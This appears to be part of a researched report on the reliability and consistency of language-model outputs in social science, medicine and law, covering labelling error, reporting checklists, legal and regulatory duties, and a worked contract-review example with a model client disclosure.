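Social scientists increasingly use models to label text and then test a hypothesis on the labels. Small labelling errors can change the result. Suppose 30% of one party's posts and 20% of another's discuss the economy, and a researcher has 300 posts from each. With correct labels, the difference is clearly significant (p is about 0.004, where 0.05 is the usual limit). A model that labels 85% of posts correctly, whether or not they discuss the economy, would on average find 36% and 29%, and the difference would no longer be significant (p is about 0.07). If the model made more mistakes on one party's posts than on the other's, the labels could also show a difference that doesn't exist.

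In *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), Baumann, Röttger and colleagues measured how often labels from language models lead to wrong research conclusions. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 published studies with 18 models and several prompts, and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. The conclusions were wrong for about 31% of the hypotheses when the labels came from the strongest models, and for about half when they came from small models. Missing a real effect was more common than finding a false one.

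Prompt wording accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in this risk. Yet a researcher who tried different models and a handful of prompts could have produced a false positive for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real effect, and reversed the direction of 68.3% of the real effects. Both findings can hold because wording made little difference on average, but a dishonest researcher needs only one combination of model and prompt that gives the desired result.

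The 31% should be interpreted carefully because errors were most common, at nearly 70%, when the correct p-value was close to 0.05. A p-value of 0.049 counts as a finding but 0.051 does not, so a second team of human coders would probably have changed some of those conclusions too. But Baumann and colleagues found no link between human coders' agreement on a task and the risk of using a model for it, so researchers can't assume that a task is safe to delegate because people agree on the labels. Using 100 human labels alone avoided false positives better than using 100,000 model labels.

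Researchers who delegate a whole analysis to a language model face the same problem at more steps. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) ran one data analysis ten times in each configuration, and the results could differ even at temperature zero.

### Professionals disagree too

In a study by Menkveld and colleagues (2024), 164 teams of finance researchers tested six hypotheses on the same data. The variation between teams' estimates was about as large as the statistical uncertainty within a single analysis. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, followed this design with 150 Claude agents and US market data. The agents disagreed because they differed on the same kinds of defensible choices as the human teams, but their disagreement covered a narrower range.

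One hypothesis concerned the yearly growth of trading volume. The middle half of the agents' estimates spanned 10.7 percentage points, nearly all because some agents counted dollars and others counted shares. Among agents that made the same choice, the middle half spanned no more than 0.25 points. Both measures are legitimate, so this disagreement is very different from a model giving two dates for one deadline. A report is at fault if it gives one estimate without saying that the other measure would have changed it, and people write such reports too.

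Professionals' beliefs can also influence their choices, and AI agents can reproduce this effect. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), researchers gave AI agents different personas and an immigration dataset that 42 human teams had already analyzed. The agents reproduced 72% of the gap in estimates between human teams with different ideologies. Across four fields, most human reviewers found the methods acceptable in 78% of the agents' reports, even though the reports reached opposing conclusions.

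The appeals cases don't show that models are more consistent than judges, because Blair-Stanek and Van Durme picked cases in which the judges had disagreed. Each court split two to one, so two of the three possible pairs of judges disagreed, compared with at most 23% for two runs of GPT-4o. The comparison is also between different judges on one side and repeated runs of the same model on the other. People do contradict their own earlier judgments, but to measure this fairly, researchers would have to give the same judge the same appeal again after enough time to forget it. Such repeat tests are slow with people and easy with models, which is partly why the figures for the two are so rarely comparable.

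*Could ChatGPT and co. replace forensic experts?* treated each of three chatbots as a single expert and repeatedly asked it for opinions on medical liability. In five of 27 groups of requests, the same chatbot reached conflicting conclusions, which would damage a human expert's credibility in court. Four of the five groups involved the more complex cases.

Inconsistency, missed diagnoses and too much trust in what a relative says are familiar human failings, but complete invention is less so. Lawyers misquote real cases, but a lawyer who makes up a whole case normally knows it, whereas a model can make one up during ordinary work.

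The other new fault is that a model can repeat one error to many users. Suppose 1,000 people ask about the tribunal deadline. If each asks a different clerk, and clerks independently make a mistake 5% of the time, about 50 people will get a wrong date, and some will discover the mistake when they compare answers. If all 1,000 ask a model that has firmly learned the old rule, they may all get 30 March, and comparing answers will make them more confident in the wrong date. However, the provider can correct the mistake for everyone at once.

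If many researchers relied on the same model, they could reach a misleading consensus because they used the same methods. Gao and Xiao found that Opus and Sonnet agents each had stable preferences for particular measures. When the agents saw the five top-rated reports, their estimates moved much closer together, but mostly because they copied the reports' methods.

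## What professionals record, test and disclose

A client, an editor or a judge who receives a model-assisted result usually sees only the finished text. To judge it, they need a record of how someone got it. Such a record seldom lets an outsider produce the same text again, but they can repeat the procedure and see whether their own result is similar. Someone using an ordinary chat product can supply only part of it:

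| What to record | Can an ordinary chat user supply it? |
|---|---|
| Exact model version (snapshot) | Usually only the name on the screen |
| Date and time | Yes |
| Full prompt and earlier messages | Yes |
| Documents supplied | Yes, but not always which passages reached the model |
| Hidden instructions and stored memory | Usually not in full |
| Temperature and other settings | Rarely |
| Number of runs, and the rule for choosing among them | Yes |
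| Who checked which parts | Yes |

*Assessing the reliability of AI-generated responses to patient-oriented lung cancer questions* tested the free web versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. It could not record the temperature, top-p threshold or seed because the interfaces did not show them, and the only model names available were the ones on the screen. Chishti and colleagues had the same difficulty with Claude's web interface and relied on visible names and timestamps. A related study, *Safety and quality of public chatbots for lung cancer prognostic information*, therefore presents its results as a description of what the public products returned during a set period, not as a lasting ranking of the models behind them.

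Only the user knows how many times they ran the prompt and how they chose among the replies; no company is withholding this information. Suppose the person with the tribunal letter wants the later deadline and asks five times. With the scores from the first example and a temperature of 1, there is a 75% chance that at least one reply gives 30 March. The person could show that reply to someone else, with the correct prompt, model name and date, and still mislead them badly.

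### Checklists for medical research

Medical researchers have some of the most detailed checklists. *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) lists 19 main items for studies that develop or test these models in health care. Authors should give the model's name and version, explain how they designed and chose their prompts, and give the date they ran a closed model. They should also report settings such as the seed and temperature where relevant. If a developer hasn't published a detail, authors should say it is unavailable.

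The item on settings and the consistency of outputs applies to studies that develop or evaluate a model, but not to those classed only as evaluations within a clinical workflow. This omission is odd, because an inconsistent answer in a clinical workflow could affect a patient. A study can belong to both classes, so careful authors would report the settings anyway.

CHART, from the CHART Collaborative's *Reporting Guideline for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* (2025), is a narrower checklist for studies that put health questions to chatbots. Researchers should report the day, city and country of their queries, how they reached the model, and whether each prompt had its own chat session. They should also publish every reply, which matters more once the provider has retired the model. An accompanying diagram has spaces for the numbers of repeat queries and discrepancies. The group had reviewed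 137 earlier studies, fewer than 40% of which reported key details such as the date or the number of chat sessions.

Neither checklist sets a minimum number of runs, so a researcher could ask each question once, report this and satisfy both. Their developers acknowledge that neither is a tool for appraising a study's quality.

A newer checklist, *Reporting checklist for foundation and large language models in medical research (REFINE)* (2026), has 44 items in six sections, one of which covers controlling randomness. About two thirds of its developers' expertise was in AI for radiology. The developers did not test the checklist with outside users before release.

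All three are advice unless a journal or funder requires them. They are also meant to change. The TRIPOD-LLM panel planned to consider revisions every three months, and the CHART group planned to review its timetable for updates by the end of 2026. Authors should therefore use the current online version where there is one.

Reporting is still poor in several fields. *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers*, a review of eight studies, found that none published its prompts in full, two gave the model's settings and one cited a reporting guideline. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* applied the TRIPOD-LLM checklist to 23 studies of kidney medicine and found that they often left out details of prompting. These reviews show why researchers need reporting checklists, but they don't show whether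 the checklists work, because some of the studies may predate them.

### What lawyers must do and what bar associations advise

Lawyers have binding duties that are older than language models. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs a court filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal claims rest on existing law or a serious argument for changing it. A lawyer who cites an invented case in a filing can face penalties under this rule, whatever tool produced the citation. Some courts have added rules about AI. The federal court for the Eastern District of Texas, for example, requires lawyers who use AI tools to review and verify the output.

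The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, is an advisory interpretation of the association's Model Rules, which bind lawyers only in the form that each state adopts. Under the opinion, how much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who uses AI to summarize a large number of contracts may not have to read them all if the lawyer has already tested the tool on a smaller set, by reading those contracts, and found its summaries accurate. The opinion doesn't specify how large that set should be or what error rate is acceptable. It also advises lawyers to tell clients about the use of AI if the clients ask, or if its output will influence a significant decision in the case.

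Several bar associations issued guidance in 2026. The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), approved on 31 October, has separate guidelines on verifying AI-assisted work and on disclosure and consent. The association has also told lawyers not to bill clients for time saved by AI or spent learning a new AI tool, according to Law360's *NY State Bar Says Attys Can't Bill Time Saved By AI*. Law360's *Ala. State Bar Sets Guidance For Atty AI Use, Billing* reports that Alabama's state bar also linked openness about AI to honest billing. A New York City Bar committee wants a national framework in the Model Rules, according to Law360's *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework*, but it would bind lawyers only in states that adopted it.

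### The NIST profile and the EU AI Act

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its Generative AI Profile in July 2024 as a voluntary companion to its framework for managing AI risks. The profile covers 12 risks, including "confabulation", NIST's term for false content that a system states confidently. NIST advises organizations not to draw broad conclusions about a system from narrow or anecdotal tests, and to keep checking the system's sources and citations after launch.

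Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, by contrast, is binding law. It requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and to perform consistently in that respect throughout their lifecycle. In the instructions for use, providers must declare the accuracy levels and the measures they used. The article doesn't set a minimum accuracy. It seems to require consistent accuracy rather than identical answers, so a system that was right 95% of the time every month might comply even if its errors fell on different people from one run to the next.

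These duties don't apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A law firm's use of AI to sort a client's contracts would normally fall outside the high-risk category.

### Sorting 2,000 contracts

Suppose the owners of a company are about to sell it. They ask a law firm which of the company's 2,000 supplier contracts require the supplier's consent to a change of owner. If the firm overlooks such a clause, the supplier may be able to end the contract after the sale. The firm uses a fixed version of a hosted model, sends it one contract at a time, and asks for a yes or no answer with the exact wording of any such clause. A simple program can then check that the quoted words appear in the contract, which catches invented clauses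 but not missed ones.

First, the firm picks 300 contracts at random. Two lawyers label each one without seeing the model's answers, and a third settles the 12 they disagree on. They find the clause in 60 contracts. On its first run, the model finds 54 of the 60 and raises 12 false alarms, so its accuracy is 94%. A program that always answered "no" would score 80%, so the 94% is less impressive than it sounds, and the six missed clauses should matter more to the client.

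The sample can miss rare kinds of contract. If ten of the 2,000 contracts use an unusual form, there is about a 20% chance that the sample of 300 includes none of them. The labels can also be wrong, since two lawyers may overlook the same clause.

The firm runs the model twice more with the same instruction. The three answers disagree on 15 of the 300 contracts, and the later runs find two of the six missed clauses. The firm then rewords the instruction without changing its meaning and runs the model once more. Eight contracts that had received three "no" answers now get a "yes", and one of these has the clause. Some of these changes may be due to chance, but the firm only wants to know which contracts a lawyer should read, so it can treat any disagreement as a warning.

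| A lawyer reads the contract if the model answers "yes" on... | Clauses found (of 60) | False alarms (of 240) | Contracts to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| the first run | 54 | 12 | 22% |
| any of three runs | 56 | 18 | 25% |
| any of three runs or the reworded run | 57 | 25 | 27% |

The firm chooses the last rule as its threshold for human review. In the sample, its reviewers read 16 more contracts than after a single run and find three more clauses. The other three clauses get a "no" in every run, so more runs would probably not help. These clauses might, for instance, treat a sale of the company as an "assignment" and deal with it in a section about something else.

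When the firm applies the rule to the other 1,700 contracts, 465 go to lawyers, who find the clause in 323. The remaining 1,235 each got four "no" answers. The firm can't apply the sample's error rate to these, because it chose the rule that worked best on that sample. So lawyers read a random 200 of them and find three missed clauses. If the rate is the same in the 1,035 they didn't read, about 16 clauses are still missing. Because this estimate is based on only three missed clauses, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 45.

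Six months later the provider retires the snapshot, and the firm reruns its 300 labelled contracts on the replacement. Accuracy on a single run rises from 94% to 96%, and repeated answers disagree on four contracts, down from 15. But the review rule misses five clauses, up from three. The new version makes fewer errors but repeats them, so disagreement between runs no longer flags them for a lawyer. The difference of two clauses could be chance, but the firm shouldn't quote the old error estimate for the new version. The retest also can't show how the model will handle kinds of contract that the company first signs after the sale.

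### Two notes to the client

The firm could send its results with either of two notes. The first is the kind that appears in chat products:

> We used artificial intelligence to help review your contracts. AI can make mistakes.

The second gives the measurements:

> We used an AI model from 2 to 6 November 2026 to look for supplier-consent clauses in your 2,000 contracts. Lawyers read 965 of the contracts and found the clause in 386. Nobody has read the other 1,035. Lawyers checked a random 200 of the contracts that the model had cleared and found three missed clauses. We therefore estimate that about 16 of the unread contracts also contain the clause, though the number could be as low as 3 or as high as 45. When we repeated the request on 300 test contracts, the model's answers differed for 5% of them. We did not check side letters or amendments stored outside the contract files. We attach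 the model's version, the instructions we gave it, and a list of the unread contracts in order of value.

After reading the first note, the client can't tell whether the firm has missed three clauses or 300. With the second, the client can decide whether to pay for more checking. If a lawyer charges $50 to read a contract, reading the other 1,035 would cost $51,750, or about $3,200 for each clause the firm expects to find, with a range of $1,150 to $17,250. A client who would lose far more than that if a typical supplier left should probably pay. A client with a few large suppliers and many small ones could pay $5,000 to have lawyers read the 100 most valuable contracts. If the client knows that the company often changed its terms by side letter, those letters are the first thing to check.

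The 5% figure is less useful for this decision because those contracts had already gone to a lawyer under the review rule. Its main use is to let clients know to expect some different answers if they rerun the model.

### Objections to testing and disclosure

Testing is expensive. The firm pays for 600 readings to label its sample, 465 to check the flagged contracts and 200 for the final check, about $63,000 in total. Reading all 2,000 contracts once would cost $100,000. A firm that trusted the model's first run would read only about 440 contracts, for $22,000, but would miss about 40 clauses without knowing it. Whether the extra $41,000 is worth paying depends on how much missed clauses cost the firm. A test of this size would make no sense for 200 contracts, because lawyers could read them all for $10,000. The firm can reuse the labelled sample, so retesting a new version costs little beyond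 running the model.

A small test can also reassure people more than it should. If the firm had tested only 20 contracts, about four would have contained the clause. A model that found all four could still be missing about half of all such clauses, by the calculation behind the 3/n rule. The ABA's example doesn't specify a test size, so it would seem to allow one this small. Reporting the range along with the result, as the second note does, addresses this problem.

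Badagi, Sen and colleagues at the software consultancy Thoughtworks argue in *AI Assurance* (2026) that testing an AI system reduces risk but never proves the system correct. They regard one passing run as weak evidence and consistently high scores over several weeks as strong evidence. This is sensible if the inputs vary, but weeks of good scores on the same 300 contracts would reveal nothing about a form of contract that isn't among them. Chishti and colleagues list this as an open problem because testers have no established way to measure how much of a model's relevant behavior a set of prompts covers.

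The most serious objection is that a disclaimer moves responsibility from the firm to the client. The second note may do this more effectively than the first. If a supplier later leaves because of a missed clause, the firm can point out that it gave the client an estimate and offered to read the rest. But unlike the first note, the second gives the client a real choice, with a price attached. It also doesn't release the lawyers from their duty to work competently. Under the ABA's Model Rules, a lawyer can't make an agreement with a client that limits liability for future malpractice unless an independent lawyer represents the client in making that agreement.

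The objection is stronger against the notices in chat products. The person with the tribunal letter can't label 300 letters to test the model. The provider could much more easily measure how often its product gets deadlines wrong and publish the result. Article 15 will require providers to declare accuracy for high-risk systems, but a general chatbot answering a question about an appeal usually won't be one.
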